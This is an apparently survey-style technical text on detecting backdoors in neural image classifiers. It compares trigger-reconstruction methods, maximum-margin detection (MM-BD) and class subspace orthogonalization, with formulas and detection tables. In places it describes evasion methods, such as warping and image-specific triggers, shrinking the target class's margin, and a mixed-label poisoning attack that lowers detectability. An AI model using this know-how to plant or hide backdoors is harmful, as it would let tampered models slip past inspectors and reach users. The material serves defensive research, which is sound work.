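A search can only find triggers that its formula can describe. PT-RED looks for a single perturbation that it can add to many images. Suppose the trigger is instead a grey patch that sets every pixel it covers to a brightness of 0.5. To reproduce it, PT-RED would have to add 0.3 to a pixel whose brightness is 0.2 in one image, and subtract 0.4 from the same pixel if its brightness is 0.9 in another. No single perturbation does both, and a rough imitation may be too large to detect, because PT-RED flags unusually small perturbations. Xiang, Miller and colleagues therefore proposed a separate detector for visible objects in *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set* (2020), to run alongside the one for faint additions.

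Their example of a visible trigger is a tennis ball placed in photographs of chihuahuas. The attacker would put the ball wherever it looks natural, so its position changes from picture to picture, but Neural Cleanse's mask stays in one place. Attackers also have a practical reason to vary the position, because when Xiang and colleagues always planted the trigger in the same spot during training, shifting it by one row or column of pixels afterwards severely weakened the attack.

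Some triggers have no fixed pixels. For example, a photo filter changes each pixel according to its original colour, and an attack named WaNet warps the whole image slightly. ABS can search for simple filters, but not for complicated transformations. Other attacks use a generator to draw a different trigger for each image. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) tested ABS on 20 models backdoored this way, and ABS missed 17 of them. It missed only 2 of 20 models backdoored with ordinary patches.

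### Searching for the trigger's effect inside the network

Wang, Mei and colleagues' own method, FeatureRE, drops the requirement of a fixed pixel pattern. They reasoned that a trigger that works on any image must set a small group of hidden activations to roughly the same values, whatever else the image contains. FeatureRE uses the Neural Cleanse formula on activations, usually those of the last convolutional layer:

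$$a' = (1-m)\odot a + m\odot q.$$

Here $a$ is a clean image's activations, $m$ selects about 5% of them, and $q$ holds the values that the trigger should produce. At the same time, FeatureRE trains a small network to transform whole images, and it takes $q$ from the transformed images' average activations to avoid values that no image would cause. Penalties keep each transformed image close to its original and keep the selected activations similar across images. If the result sends more than 80% of clean images to the candidate class, FeatureRE reports a backdoor.

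Its average detection accuracy was 93% across patch, filter, warping and image-specific triggers, using ten clean images per class. The researchers then trained models in which the trigger's activations depended on the rest of the image, and detection accuracy dropped to 65%. Guessing would give 50% if, as in the main tests, half the models were clean. The evasion also reduced the models' accuracy on clean images from 94.3% to 87.4%, which is a drawback for the attacker.

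Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, generalised the formula in another way:

$$x' = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x) + m\odot p\big).$$

The function $\phi$ converts an image into another representation, and $\phi^{-1}$ converts it back. If $\phi$ leaves the image unchanged, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. With a suitable $\phi$, a warp or a filter could also be represented as a fixed pattern. The inspector doesn't have to know which representation the attacker used, because the search learns $\phi$ and its inverse as two small neural networks, along with the mask and pattern. The search also requires that the trigger's activations produce the target class even when combined with the remaining activations of a different image.

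UNICORN's reconstructed triggers had an average attack success rate of 95.6% across eight kinds of attack. This rate doesn't measure how well UNICORN detects backdoored models, since a search with this much freedom might also build an effective trigger for a clean model.

BTI-DBF, from 2024, removes the need to search class by class. It starts by dividing the last hidden layer's activations into those that support correct answers and the rest:

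$$\min_m\; L\big(h(m\odot a),\,y\big) - L\big(h((1-m)\odot a),\,y\big),$$

where $h$ is the final layer, $y$ is the image's correct class and $L$ is the prediction error. The activations that the mask keeps should give the right answer, and those it leaves out should give a wrong one. BTI-DBF then trains a generator to alter images so that the second group changes as much as possible and the first as little as possible.

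Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, found that the formula doesn't limit the mask's size, so the search can keep almost every activation and leave hardly anything in the group that should contain the backdoor. In their tests, BTI-DBF detected only 5 of 20 models backdoored with simple patches. Adding a penalty on the mask's size, much like the one in Neural Cleanse, raised this to 18.

BAN, their own detector, does not reconstruct a trigger. Unlike the other searches, it changes the network's weights, though only for the test, using gradient ascent to find the small change that causes the most errors on clean images. These errors are spread over many classes in a clean network but tend to fall in the target class in a backdoored one, because the change activates the backdoor. BAN strengthens this effect by using the penalised mask to suppress the ordinary activations. It assumes that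 a backdoor is more sensitive to such weight changes than ordinary classes are.

Xu and colleagues tested these methods on CIFAR10 with three network designs and 20 models of each design per attack. The table shows the total number of models flagged across the three designs, out of 60 in each column.

| Method | Patch | Blended image | Warping | Image-specific trigger | Coarser colours | No backdoor |
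|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 56 | 59 | 34 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| FeatureRE | 46 | 48 | 47 | 37 | 33 | 10 |
| UNICORN | 49 | 55 | 55 | 44 | 40 | 20 |
| BTI-DBF with size penalty | 53 | 55 | 48 | 54 | 50 | 9 |
| BAN | 59 | 55 | 59 | 59 | 58 | 0 |

The more general searches found triggers that Neural Cleanse could not represent, but they missed more of the simple patches than it did. Xu and colleagues attribute this to patches affecting the last hidden layer less than the more elaborate triggers do. False alarms are a worse problem, since UNICORN flagged a third of the clean models. This suggests that a flexible search often finds a "trigger" even when nobody planted one.

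BAN's lead deserves some caution because its inventors ran the comparison. Results for the other methods have also varied between teams. On CIFAR10, FeatureRE's inventors detected 20 of 20 models with patch triggers and 19 of 20 with image-specific triggers. Xu and colleagues, using FeatureRE on the same dataset and type of network, detected 14 and 15. Neural Cleanse raised no false alarms in the BAN comparison, but it wrongly flagged 4 of 25 clean models in the PT-RED comparison.

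Most of these experiments also used strongly planted backdoors. Later tests at lower poisoning rates found weaker performance (the figures are given under class subspace orthogonalization). Maximum-margin detection avoids the problem of the trigger's form in a different way, by searching without assuming a trigger.

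## Detecting a backdoor by each class's maximum margin

MM-BD, short for maximum-margin backdoor detection, needs no clean images. For each class, the inspector searches for the input that gives that class the largest possible lead over its strongest rival, whatever the input looks like. If one class reaches a far larger lead than the others, it is probably the target of a backdoor. Wang and colleagues expect that in a model with target class $t$,

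$$\max_{x} m_t(x) \gg \max_{x} m_c(x) \quad \text{for every other class } c,$$

where $m_c(x)$ is the logit margin and $x$ ranges over all permitted inputs. For colour images, that means every grid of pixels with values between 0 and 1, including grids that look like nothing at all.

### Why a repeated trigger should stand out

A trigger is the same in every poisoned image, whereas the natural features of a class vary, and the trigger must also override the evidence for the image's real class. Wang and colleagues argue that the network therefore overfits the trigger, responding to it far more strongly than correct labelling requires. Raising the target class's logit and lowering the others both widen the margin.

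They illustrated the idea with a network that has only two input numbers, so each input is a point on a plane. Each of the three classes had 500 training points, grouped in many small clusters to imitate the variety of natural features. They added 10 poisoned points labelled as class 3 to one copy of the data and 100 to another, then trained a network with three hidden layers on each. Both networks classified nearly 91% of clean test points correctly, and the backdoors worked 92% and 99% of the time. When the researchers plotted each class's margin as a height above the plane, class 3 had an abnormally high peak in both networks, which was more obvious with 100 poisoned points. The highest peak is visible on a plane, but a colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 input numbers, so the inspector has to rely on gradient ascent.

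There is some evidence of the suppression effect in a real image classifier. When Wang and colleagues maximised only the deer logit in a network whose backdoor targets the class "deer", the logits of the other nine classes ended up much lower than in a clean network after the same search.

Maximising the margin directly works better, however, than raising the logit and then computing the margin. In a clean network trained on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, raising the logit for "plunger" raised the logit for "drumstick" almost as much, possibly because the objects look alike. This left "plunger" with a small margin. When many classes have such a lookalike, the margins of the few without one seem abnormally large, which causes false alarms. Maximising the margin directly gave most classes reasonably large margins.

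### What the 2τ bound proves

Wang and colleagues also give a short derivation for a linear model, in which each logit is a weighted sum of the inputs, $g_c(x) = w_c \cdot x$. Suppose that after training, every example, clean or poisoned, has a margin of at least $\tau$ for its label. A clean image $x_s$ of source class $s$ then satisfies

$$g_s(x_s) - g_t(x_s) \geq \tau.$$

The attacker adds the trigger $v$ to this image and labels the result $t$, so

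$$g_t(x_s + v) - g_s(x_s + v) \geq \tau.$$

In a linear model, the logit of a sum is the sum of the logits. Adding the two inequalities therefore cancels $x_s$ and leaves

$$g_t(v) - g_s(v) \geq 2\tau.$$

The trigger has to overcome the source class's lead of at least $\tau$ and then give the target class a lead of $\tau$. Wang and colleagues conclude that the target class's maximum margin is at least $2\tau$, twice the margin guaranteed for an ordinary example.

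The derivation doesn't quite establish this. It compares the target with a single source class, but the margin depends on the highest-scoring other class, which may be a third one. If the attacker poisons images from every other class, the inequality holds for all of them and this problem goes away. The derivation also treats the trigger alone as an input, but a trigger that darkens some pixels has negative values and isn't a valid image.

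A more serious problem is that $\tau$ and $2\tau$ are both lower bounds, and nothing limits the maximum margins of the other classes. Suppose a linear model has two classes, "cat" and "truck", and "truck" is the attacker's target. Each cat photograph shows one of ten different cat features, each of which adds 2 to the margin for "cat". Every truck photograph shows the same truck feature, which adds 2 to the margin for "truck", and the trigger adds 4 to that margin. Every training example has a margin of exactly 2, including a cat with the trigger, where the trigger's 4 outweighs the cat feature's 2. The trigger alone has a margin of 4, as the bound requires. But a search can combine all ten cat features to reach a margin of 20 for "cat", while the best possible input for "truck" reaches only 6. The variety of natural features, which is supposed to keep ordinary margins low, raises the maximum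 margin here by giving the search more features to combine.

Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2023), in *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers*, extend the inequality to deep networks with a small trigger $\delta$:

$$\delta \cdot \nabla (g_t - g_s)(x_s) > 2\tau.$$

This first-order approximation treats the network as linear near one image. It means that the trigger shifts the gap between the two logits by more than $2\tau$, from below $-\tau$ to above $\tau$. That does not imply that any input has a margin of $2\tau$, so the case for MM-BD depends on experiments.

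### From margins to an alarm

The inspector runs gradient ascent on each class's margin, clipping pixels to the permitted range. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues stopped each search once the margin changed by less than 0.001% between steps. They ran 30 searches per class from random starting points and kept the highest margin for each class. A ten-class model therefore needs 300 searches and yields ten detection statistics.

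The largest of these, $r_{\max}$, belongs to the suspected target class. The inspector sets it aside and fits a probability distribution to the other nine. Wang and colleagues use a Gamma distribution, which allows only positive values and has a longer tail on the right. It serves as the null distribution, an estimate of the margins that classes reach when no backdoor targets them. If $H_0(r)$ is the share of this distribution below $r$, and $K$ is the number of classes, the p-value is

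$$p = 1 - H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1}.$$

The exponent accounts for the inspector having picked the largest margin. With ten classes, $H_0(r_{\max})^9$ is the probability that nine independent draws from the null distribution all fall below $r_{\max}$, so $p$ is the probability that at least one reaches it. Wang and colleagues raise an alarm when $p$ is below 0.05.

Suppose the nine smaller margins average 50, with a standard deviation of 5. A Gamma distribution with this average and spread has 99.9% of its values below about 67. If the tenth class's margin is 67, then $p = 1 - 0.999^9 = 0.009$, and the inspector flags the model. If it is only 62.4, then $H_0 = 0.99$ and $p = 1 - 0.99^9 = 0.086$, so the inspector doesn't flag the model. In a model with 100 classes, even $H_0 = 0.999$ would give $p = 0.094$, because with more classes, the largest margin is more likely to be that high by chance.

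In theory, the test should flag 5% of clean models. The actual rate is likely to be higher when there are few classes, because nine margins, for example, give only a rough estimate of the distribution's tail. Excluding the largest margin from the fit raises the rate further. In a clean model, that margin comes from the same distribution as the others, so a distribution fitted without it is too low and too narrow.

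### Results on images

Wang and colleagues tested five triggers on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and on GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). For CIFAR-10, they used 500 to 2,000 poisoned images and 50,000 clean ones, and the average attack success rate was above 91% for every trigger. In the CIFAR-100 and GTSRB attacks, every class except the target was a source. The table shows how often MM-BD detected the backdoor and identified the right target class. Each figure comes from 30 models, or from ten if marked with an asterisk.

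| Trigger | CIFAR-10, one source class | CIFAR-10, nine source classes | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint chessboard over the whole image | 86.7% | 90.0% | 60%* | 73.3% |
| One brightened pixel | 83.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Small patch of random noise | 90.0% | 100% | 100% | 100%* |
| Small patch of one colour | 76.7% | 100% | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| Small noise patch, blended in at 20% | 86.7% | 100% | 100%* | 100% |

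On TinyImageNet, they tried only the noise patch. MM-BD detected nine of ten backdoored models and passed all ten clean ones.

The other detection methods did well mainly on the triggers that their formulas describe. On CIFAR-10, PT-RED detected at least 97% of the chessboard triggers but no more than 23% of the solid patches. Neural Cleanse detected at least 77% of the solid patches but only about a third of the blended triggers. MM-BD's lowest detection rate on CIFAR-10 was 76.7%.

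The method works better on backdoors with more source classes, although Wang and colleagues describe it as effective for any number. On CIFAR-10, it found 98% of the backdoors with nine source classes and 85% of those with one. The limits of the $2\tau$ argument may explain this. With one source class, the trigger only has to raise the target class's logit above that class's, and a third class's logit may stay close to the target's.

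MM-BD was also fast. On the same graphics card, it took an average of 27 seconds per CIFAR-10 model, compared with 308 for Neural Cleanse. On TinyImageNet, it took about eight minutes, and Neural Cleanse took just over three hours.

False alarms were less satisfactory. Wang and colleagues report the following results for CIFAR-10 at different thresholds.

| Alarm when $p$ is below | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged |
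|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 91.3% | 11.3% |
| 0.02 | 88.0% | 11.3% |
| 0.01 | 85.3% | 6.7% |
| 0.005 | 82.3% | 0% |

At the standard threshold of 0.05, the false positive rate was more than twice the theoretical 5%. (The main results put it at 13.3%, or four models in 30, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) Lowering the threshold to 0.005 removed every false alarm and reduced the detection rate by nine percentage points. That tradeoff looks good, though a real inspector has to choose the threshold without knowing which models are clean. Even if the true false positive rate were 5%, a set of 30 clean models would produce no false alarms about one time in five.

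### Other attacks and other data

In the clean-label attack that Wang and colleagues tested, the attacker distorts the chosen images before adding the trigger, to make their ordinary features less useful for classification. The poisoning rates below must be shares of the target class's images, because that class makes up only a tenth of CIFAR-10.

| Share of target-class images poisoned | Attack success rate | Models detected |
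|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 11.3% | 1 of 10 |
| 1.5% | 65.1% | 6 of 10 |
| 6% | 88.3% | 8 of 10 |
| 25% | 94.1% | 10 of 10 |

MM-BD's misses in the first row hardly matter, since the backdoor rarely works in those models. Its four misses among the ten models in the second row are more worrying, because an attacker who can try several times would still find a 65% success rate useful.

The maximum-margin method did better on triggers that defeat many reconstruction methods. It detected all ten models with a warping trigger and eight of the ten models whose trigger differs for each image. Wang and colleagues explain that image-specific triggers still share features inside the network, even though their pixels differ.

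They also trained five backdoored models with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single example. The margins of all classes shrank, but MM-BD still detected all five backdoors because it compares classes within the same model. However, the models were only 58% accurate on clean images.

MM-BD also works on data other than images. On recordings of spoken commands, with a trigger that occupied 40 of the 8,000 numbers in each recording, it correctly classified all ten backdoored models and all ten clean ones. It did worse on point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space. With a small cluster of extra points as the trigger, it detected seven of ten backdoored models and flagged two of ten clean ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that the clean models contained naturally occurring backdoors.

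### Later tests

*LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026), by a separate team, compared MM-BD with two other methods. MM-BD ranked the correct target class first in 80.0% of backdoored image models, compared with 35.1% for Neural Cleanse and 86.7% for the paper's own method. These figures cover only backdoored models, so they don't include false alarms.

MM-BD's results varied greatly with the network design. On traffic signs, it picked the right class for every DenseNet and vision transformer model, but for only half of the ResNet-18 models and none of the VGG-19 models. Each of these figures comes from only a handful of models. Still, Wang and colleagues had tested only one design on traffic signs, so their results couldn't have revealed such differences.

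Arazzi and Nocera also planted their backdoors with a high poisoning rate, 20%. Miller and Kesidis, two of MM-BD's inventors, co-wrote *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, which reports a harder test using the lowest poisoning rates that still gave an attack success rate of about 90%. The table compares the original results with the new ones for CIFAR-10 backdoors with one source class and the same network design.

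| Trigger | Original poisoning rate | Detected | New poisoning rate | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 4% | 86.7% | 0.2% | 32% |
| Noise patch | 1% | 90.0% | 0.1% | 66% |
| One pixel | 2% | 83.3% | 3% | 68% |
| Blended patch | 2% | 86.7% | 2% | 52% |

The drop in the first two rows fits the hypothesis, because a trigger that appears less often should cause less overfitting. The last two rows don't fit it, since the poisoning rate was the same or higher. The new models trained for 100 passes through the data instead of 60, but neither paper tested whether this matters.

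With nine source classes, MM-BD still detected 82% to 100% of the backdoors using each of these four triggers. It found only 30% of the clean-label backdoors and none of those triggered by a slight coarsening of the image's colours. Raising the poisoning rate to 10% increased these figures to 78% and 66%. The false positive rate was 14% on CIFAR-10, 24% on traffic signs and 22% on a 40-class selection from TinyImageNet. The earlier TinyImageNet test, which gave no false alarms on ten clean models, probably understated the false positive rate.

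### When there are no ordinary classes to compare

MM-BD assumes that at most one class has a backdoor. In an all-to-all attack, every class is the target for images of some other class. All the margins are then abnormal, so the inspector has no normal ones from which to estimate the null distribution.

Wang and colleagues built ten such models for CIFAR-10 and compared their margins with those of ten clean models. A fixed threshold separated the two groups almost perfectly. Over false positive rates from 0 to 25%, the area under the detection curve was 0.247 out of a possible 0.25. The size of a margin is therefore informative even when no class stands out, but the inspector would need clean models or other knowledge of the task to set the threshold.

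Having only a few classes causes a similar problem. With two classes, as in the film-review model, only one margin is left for estimating the null distribution. Even with ten classes, the conference reviewers listed the high false positive rate as a concern.

### Clean models with one dominant class

An abnormally large margin can also come from unbalanced training data. Wang and colleagues trained clean CIFAR-10 models with 1,000 images in each of nine classes and more in the "truck" class. This caused false alarms only when the surplus of trucks was severe. Imbalance may also explain the false alarms on traffic signs, which occurred even though the 43 classes provide plenty of margins for estimating the null distribution.

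Dirty-label poisoning also creates some imbalance, because it adds images to the target class. To test whether MM-BD was detecting only this imbalance, Wang and colleagues trained a backdoored model with exactly 4,000 images in every class. MM-BD still detected the backdoor, with a p-value of 0.00000027.

An inspector who has clean test images may recognise severe imbalance in the training data, because it lowers accuracy on the rare classes, whereas a successful backdoor barely affects accuracy. In one of Wang, Miller and Kesidis's experiments on CIFAR-10, the most common class had 100 times as many training images as the rarest. Accuracy on a balanced test set was 73.4%, compared with 93.2% after training on balanced data. With a ratio of 10, accuracy was 87.8%, a drop that would be harder to notice. A model trained on unbalanced data can also have a backdoor.

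Wang, Miller and Kesidis also tried to repair models by capping hidden-layer activations, choosing the caps to reduce every class's maximum margin. For five of six kinds of backdoor, this cut the attack success rate from over 94% to under 5% and lowered accuracy on clean images by two or three points. For the sixth, the chessboard, the success rate fell to 26% on average. These results support a link between large margins and backdoors, but an earlier version of the caps that didn't target margins worked about as well on most of the attacks.

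The evidence for a similar link in unbalanced models is weaker. A variant of the caps raised accuracy on the unbalanced CIFAR-10 model from 73.4% to 81.0%, but accuracy still reached 80.1% without the penalty on large margins, so most of the improvement must have come from fitting the caps to a small balanced set of images.

Balanced data can also contain a pattern that works like a trigger although nobody planted it, called a natural or intrinsic backdoor. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports 315 of these in 56 normally trained models, with at least one in each. Existing scanners found at most 65 of them. The main cause was the make-up of the training data. Some natural triggers were smaller than the planted ones, and an attacker could use them without poisoning anything. If a detector flagged such a model, the weakness would be real even though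 nobody had tampered with the model.

Although natural backdoors are common, MM-BD probably avoids flagging nearly every clean model because it responds to differences between classes. Natural patterns that raise all the margins by similar amounts also raise the null distribution, so a false alarm requires one class to have a much stronger or more uniform pattern than the rest.

A dominant natural class can also hide a real backdoor. In the earlier example, the target class reached a margin of 67 while the other nine averaged 50, which gave a p-value of 0.009. Suppose one of those nine reaches 66 through its ordinary features. The fitted distribution becomes much wider, which raises the p-value to nearly 0.2, so the inspector judges the model clean.

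Other detectors can sometimes tell natural triggers from planted ones by examining the reconstructed trigger. *EX-RAY* (Liu, 2021) compares the trigger's features with those that normally distinguish the two classes, and treats the trigger as natural if they match. This removed 78–100% of ABS's false alarms but increased missed detections by up to 30%.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks Against Point Cloud Classifiers* (2021) attributes intrinsic backdoors to similarity between the source and target classes. Adding points in one common place sets off a planted backdoor for every object in the source class, but the best place to add them for an intrinsic backdoor varies by object. MM-BD can't use either test because it produces only a class and its margin. Wang and colleagues consider it an open problem to rule out intrinsic backdoors in general.

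They also trained a clean model to have an unusually large margin for one class. Its accuracy was a normal 91.4%, but its p-value was about one in 80 billion, far smaller than that of the backdoored model trained on balanced data. A tiny p-value therefore shows only that one class's margin is very unusual, not how likely the model is to have a backdoor. Conversely, an attacker who controls training can shrink the target class's margin enough to escape detection, though this reduces accuracy and reliability and takes more computing time.

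Most of the accidental errors occur because a class's maximum margin combines the effect of any trigger with the effect of the class's ordinary features. Class subspace orthogonalization tries to remove the effect of the ordinary features, which requires a few clean images of each class.

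## Removing a class's ordinary features from the search

A class that is easy to recognise, such as a stop sign, can mislead both trigger reconstruction and a margin search. According to *Universal Soldier* (2023), which describes another reconstruction method, on simple data the trigger is usually stronger than the class's own features. With traffic signs or larger datasets, ordinary features can produce a change about as small as a trigger.

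Guangmingmei Yang, David Miller and George Kesidis introduced class subspace orthogonalization (CSO) in December 2025, in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. CSO restricts the search's use of a class's ordinary features. Without those features, a class with no backdoor should lose most of its score, while the target class should keep the part that comes from the trigger.

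### The linear case

In a linear classifier, the highest logit class $k$ can reach on an input of length 1 is the length of its weight vector $w_k$, as in the earlier two-number example. Suppose an ordinary class has weights (5, 0, 0) and the attacker's target class has weights (0, 3, 4), where the 4 is the response to the trigger. The ordinary class reaches its maximum logit of 5 at the input (1, 0, 0). The target class has the same maximum, which it reaches at (0, 0.6, 0.8), because 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. An inspector comparing these maxima would have no reason to suspect either class.

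We now remove each class's ordinary features from the search. For the ordinary class, the first input number must be 0, so the logit is 0 whatever the other two numbers are. For the target class, the second number must be 0, and the highest possible logit is 4, at the input (0, 0, 1).

The general derivation assumes that training builds an ordinary class's weights by adding up multiples of that class's examples, $w_k = \sum_i \gamma_i x_i$, with no negative $\gamma_i$. The target class's weights also contain a multiple of a triggered example $b$:

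$$w_t = \sum_i \gamma_i x_i + \alpha b.$$

CSO requires the input to be perpendicular to every clean example of the class being searched, so $x \cdot x_i = 0$ for all $i$. Every term of an ordinary class's logit then vanishes. The clean terms of the target's logit vanish too, which leaves only $b_\perp$, the part of $\alpha b$ that is perpendicular to all the clean examples:

$$\max_{\lVert x \rVert = 1} w_t \cdot x = \lVert b_\perp \rVert.$$

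This is above zero unless the triggered example is a combination of clean target-class examples. In the worked example, $b_\perp$ is (0, 0, 4).

Yang, Miller and Kesidis say their assumptions hold for the multi-class perceptron, an early learning rule, but the assumptions don't hold for its standard version. That version subtracts each misclassified example from the weights of the class the model wrongly chose, so an ordinary class's weights contain pieces of other classes' examples and its score doesn't fall to 0. The constraint can also remove too much. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, each made of 3,072 numbers, so almost any image, with or without a trigger, may be a combination of one class's examples.

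The derivation also concerns logits, and margins behave differently. In the example, the input (0, −0.6, −0.8) uses none of the ordinary class's features, but it lowers the target's logit to −5 and so gives the ordinary class a margin of 5. Pixels can't be negative, but an image can still contain features that lower a rival class's logit. The evidence for combining CSO with margins, the most successful version, therefore comes from experiments.

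### Measuring features inside the network

A deep network recognises a dog in many positions and poses, so its features are hard to describe pixel by pixel. Yang, Miller and Kesidis instead divide the network at a hidden layer. Let $a(x)$ be the activations of that layer and $h$ the rest of the network. For each class $k$, the inspector uses a small set $D_k$ of clean images to learn a mask $v_k$, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every activation:

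$$\min_{v_k} \sum_{x \in D_k} \Big[ L\big(h(v_k \odot a(x)), k\big) - L\big(h((1-v_k) \odot a(x)), k\big) \Big].$$

Here $L$ is the prediction error. The activations the mask keeps should be enough to recognise the class, and the ones it leaves out should not be.

BTI-DBF uses nearly the same formula, but with one mask for all classes. Neither formula limits the mask's size, and in one model that Xu and colleagues tested, the values in the shared mask added up to 98% of the maximum possible. Still, separate masks must have some benefit, because replacing them with a single shared mask lowered the detection of noise patches from 96% to 88%.

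The penalty measures how closely the searched image resembles the class inside the network:

$$C_t(x) = \frac{1}{|D_t|} \sum_{x' \in D_t} \max\Big(0,\ \cos\big(a(x),\, v_t \odot a(x')\big)\Big).$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Replacing negative values with 0 removes any reward for activations that point away from the class's features. Without this step, detection of noise patches fell from 96% to 70%.

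For the margin search, the new objective is

$$\max_x\; m_t(x) - \lambda\, C_t(x).$$

The detection statistic is the margin of the image found, without the penalty, and the outlier test is the one MM-BD uses.

This is still a search over inputs, so it can reach only those activations that some permitted image produces. At each step, the program runs the current image through the network and computes the penalty from the hidden activations. The backward pass then carries the gradient of both terms back to the pixels, and only the pixels are updated.

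A penalty discourages ordinary features without forbidding them, so the result depends on its weight $\lambda$. Suppose the linear example used a penalty on the inputs themselves. Using the ordinary class's own feature adds 5 to its logit and $\lambda$ to the penalty, so the logit stays at 5 until $\lambda$ exceeds 5. The search drops the target's own feature once $\lambda$ reaches 3, which lowers the target's logit to 4. At $\lambda = 4$, the target would look less suspicious than the ordinary class. The scores become 0 for the ordinary class and 4 for the target only when $\lambda$ exceeds 5.

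The same penalty can be part of any search that relies partly on a class's ordinary features. Yang, Miller and Kesidis tried four.

| Search | What it adjusts | Suspicious result | Penalty weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin (MM-BD) | the whole image | a large margin | 400 |
| Logit | the whole image | a large logit | 400 |
| Neural Cleanse | a mask and pattern stamped on clean images | a small mask | 0.01 |
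| PT-RED | a perturbation added to clean images | a small perturbation | 0.1 |

In the last two, the program computes the penalty for every altered image and adds up the results. Neural Cleanse then has two masks with different jobs: the one over the pixels locates the trigger, and the one over the activations identifies the class's features. The weights differ because the researchers tried to balance the penalty against objectives of very different sizes. (Li and colleagues later adapted CSO to language models, as a later section explains.)

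### Tests with few poisoned images

The researchers used the harder test described earlier, with as few poisoned images as each attack needed, and trained ten backdoored models per attack. For the noise patch on CIFAR-10, 50 poisoned images among 50,000 were enough. They ran every detector five times, with different random starts, on each backdoored model and on each of ten clean models, so each percentage comes from 50 trials but only ten models. The detectors that use clean images had ten per class, except PT-RED, which had 100, and BTI-DBF, which had 250.

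The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 backdoors with one source class.

| Detector | Noise patch | Chessboard | One pixel | Blended patch | Warping | Image-specific | Coarser colours | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNICORN | 80% | 28% | 80% | 28% | 18% | 28% | 54% | 48% |
| BTI-DBF, low threshold | 84% | 86% | 100% | 74% | 24% | 60% | 46% | 100% |
| BTI-DBF, high threshold | 42% | 60% | 66% | 44% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
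| Neural Cleanse | 94% | 70% | 78% | 60% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 28% |
| Neural Cleanse with CSO | 90% | 82% | 96% | 76% | 14% | 56% | 8% | 30% |
| PT-RED | 10% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 10% | 40% | 0% | 38% |
| PT-RED with CSO | 12% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 10% | 60% | 12% | 28% |
| Margin | 66% | 32% | 68% | 52% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 14% |
| Margin with CSO | 96% | 78% | 100% | 84% | 20% | 48% | 36% | 4% |

CSO improved the margin search on every trigger and also reduced its false alarms. This is stronger evidence than a higher detection rate alone, because a looser threshold would have increased both detections and false alarms. PT-RED still did better on the chessboard and the blended patch, but it flagged more than a quarter of the clean models even with CSO. It also kept missing noise patches, because its formula can't describe them and removing a class's features doesn't change that.

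The low poisoning rates made the older detectors much less effective. With nine source classes, UNICORN detected 54% of the noise patches at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, compared with the 95% that its inventors had reported at 5%. BTI-DBF's rate fell from 100% to 72%. BTI-DBF originally could not classify a model as clean, because it always identified the most frequently predicted class as the target. Yang, Miller and Kesidis added the thresholds in the table.

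The poisoning rate alone can't explain why detection of the warping backdoors rose from 0% to only 20%. At the same 5% rate but with nine source classes, the margin search detected 90% of them without CSO and 88% with it. CSO made more difference to the clean-label attack with that setup, raising detection from 30% to 76%, and to the coarser colours, from 0% to 36%. At a 10% poisoning rate, the margin search with CSO detected 100% of the clean-label backdoors and 88% of those using the coarser colours.

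The other datasets gave similar results. False alarms fell from 24% to 14% on traffic signs and from 22% to 12% on the 40 TinyImageNet classes. For chessboard triggers with seven source classes, detection rose from 18% to 80% on traffic signs and from 18% to 68% on TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10 with the noise patch, CSO also raised detection from 68% to 92% for VGG-16, an older image network, and from 42% to 78% for a vision transformer.

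Two newer detectors avoid the search. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* feeds random activations into the network's final part and checks whether one class responds too often. It detected 99.0% of more than 6,000 backdoored models and flagged 2.1% of over 700 clean ones, taking 13 milliseconds per model. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* examines only the final layer's weights. It reports detecting 97.2% of backdoored models and flagging 0.95% of clean ones, in about one millisecond per model. These figures aren't directly comparable with the table because the models and poisoning rates differ, but they weaken the case for gradient ascent if the inspector only wants to know which image models to distrust.

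### Mixing correct and incorrect labels

A backdoor meant for one source class usually affects others as well. When Yang, Miller and Kesidis planted a noise patch to make a model classify images of one class as another, the patch also made the model assign 54% of images from the remaining classes to the target class. They call this collateral damage, and it makes the backdoor easier to notice by accident.

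Their mixed-label attack reduces it. The attacker puts the trigger on some source-class images and labels them as the target, as usual, but also puts it on images from the other classes and leaves their labels correct. The network then learns to associate the trigger with the target only on source-class images. The main tests used equal numbers of wrongly and correctly labelled trigger images. The attacker doesn't need any control over training.

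| Trigger and labels | Collateral damage | Margin | Margin with CSO | Logit with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch, wrong labels only | 54% | 66% | 96% | 88% |
| Noise patch, mixed | 25% | 40% | 70% | 46% |
| Chessboard, wrong labels only | 58% | 32% | 78% | 78% |
| Chessboard, mixed | 24% | 0% | 66% | 46% |
| One pixel, wrong labels only | 36% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| One pixel, mixed | 4% | 20% | 94% | 46% |
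| Blended patch, wrong labels only | 42% | 52% | 84% | 78% |
| Blended patch, mixed | 6% | 12% | 78% | 72% |

Mixed labels made every trigger harder to detect, probably because the trigger doesn't have to put the target ahead of every other class, which is also why MM-BD does worse with a single source class. This could also explain why warping and coarser colours were the two triggers that the plain margin search never detected, since their collateral damage with one source class was only 3.6% and 2.5%.

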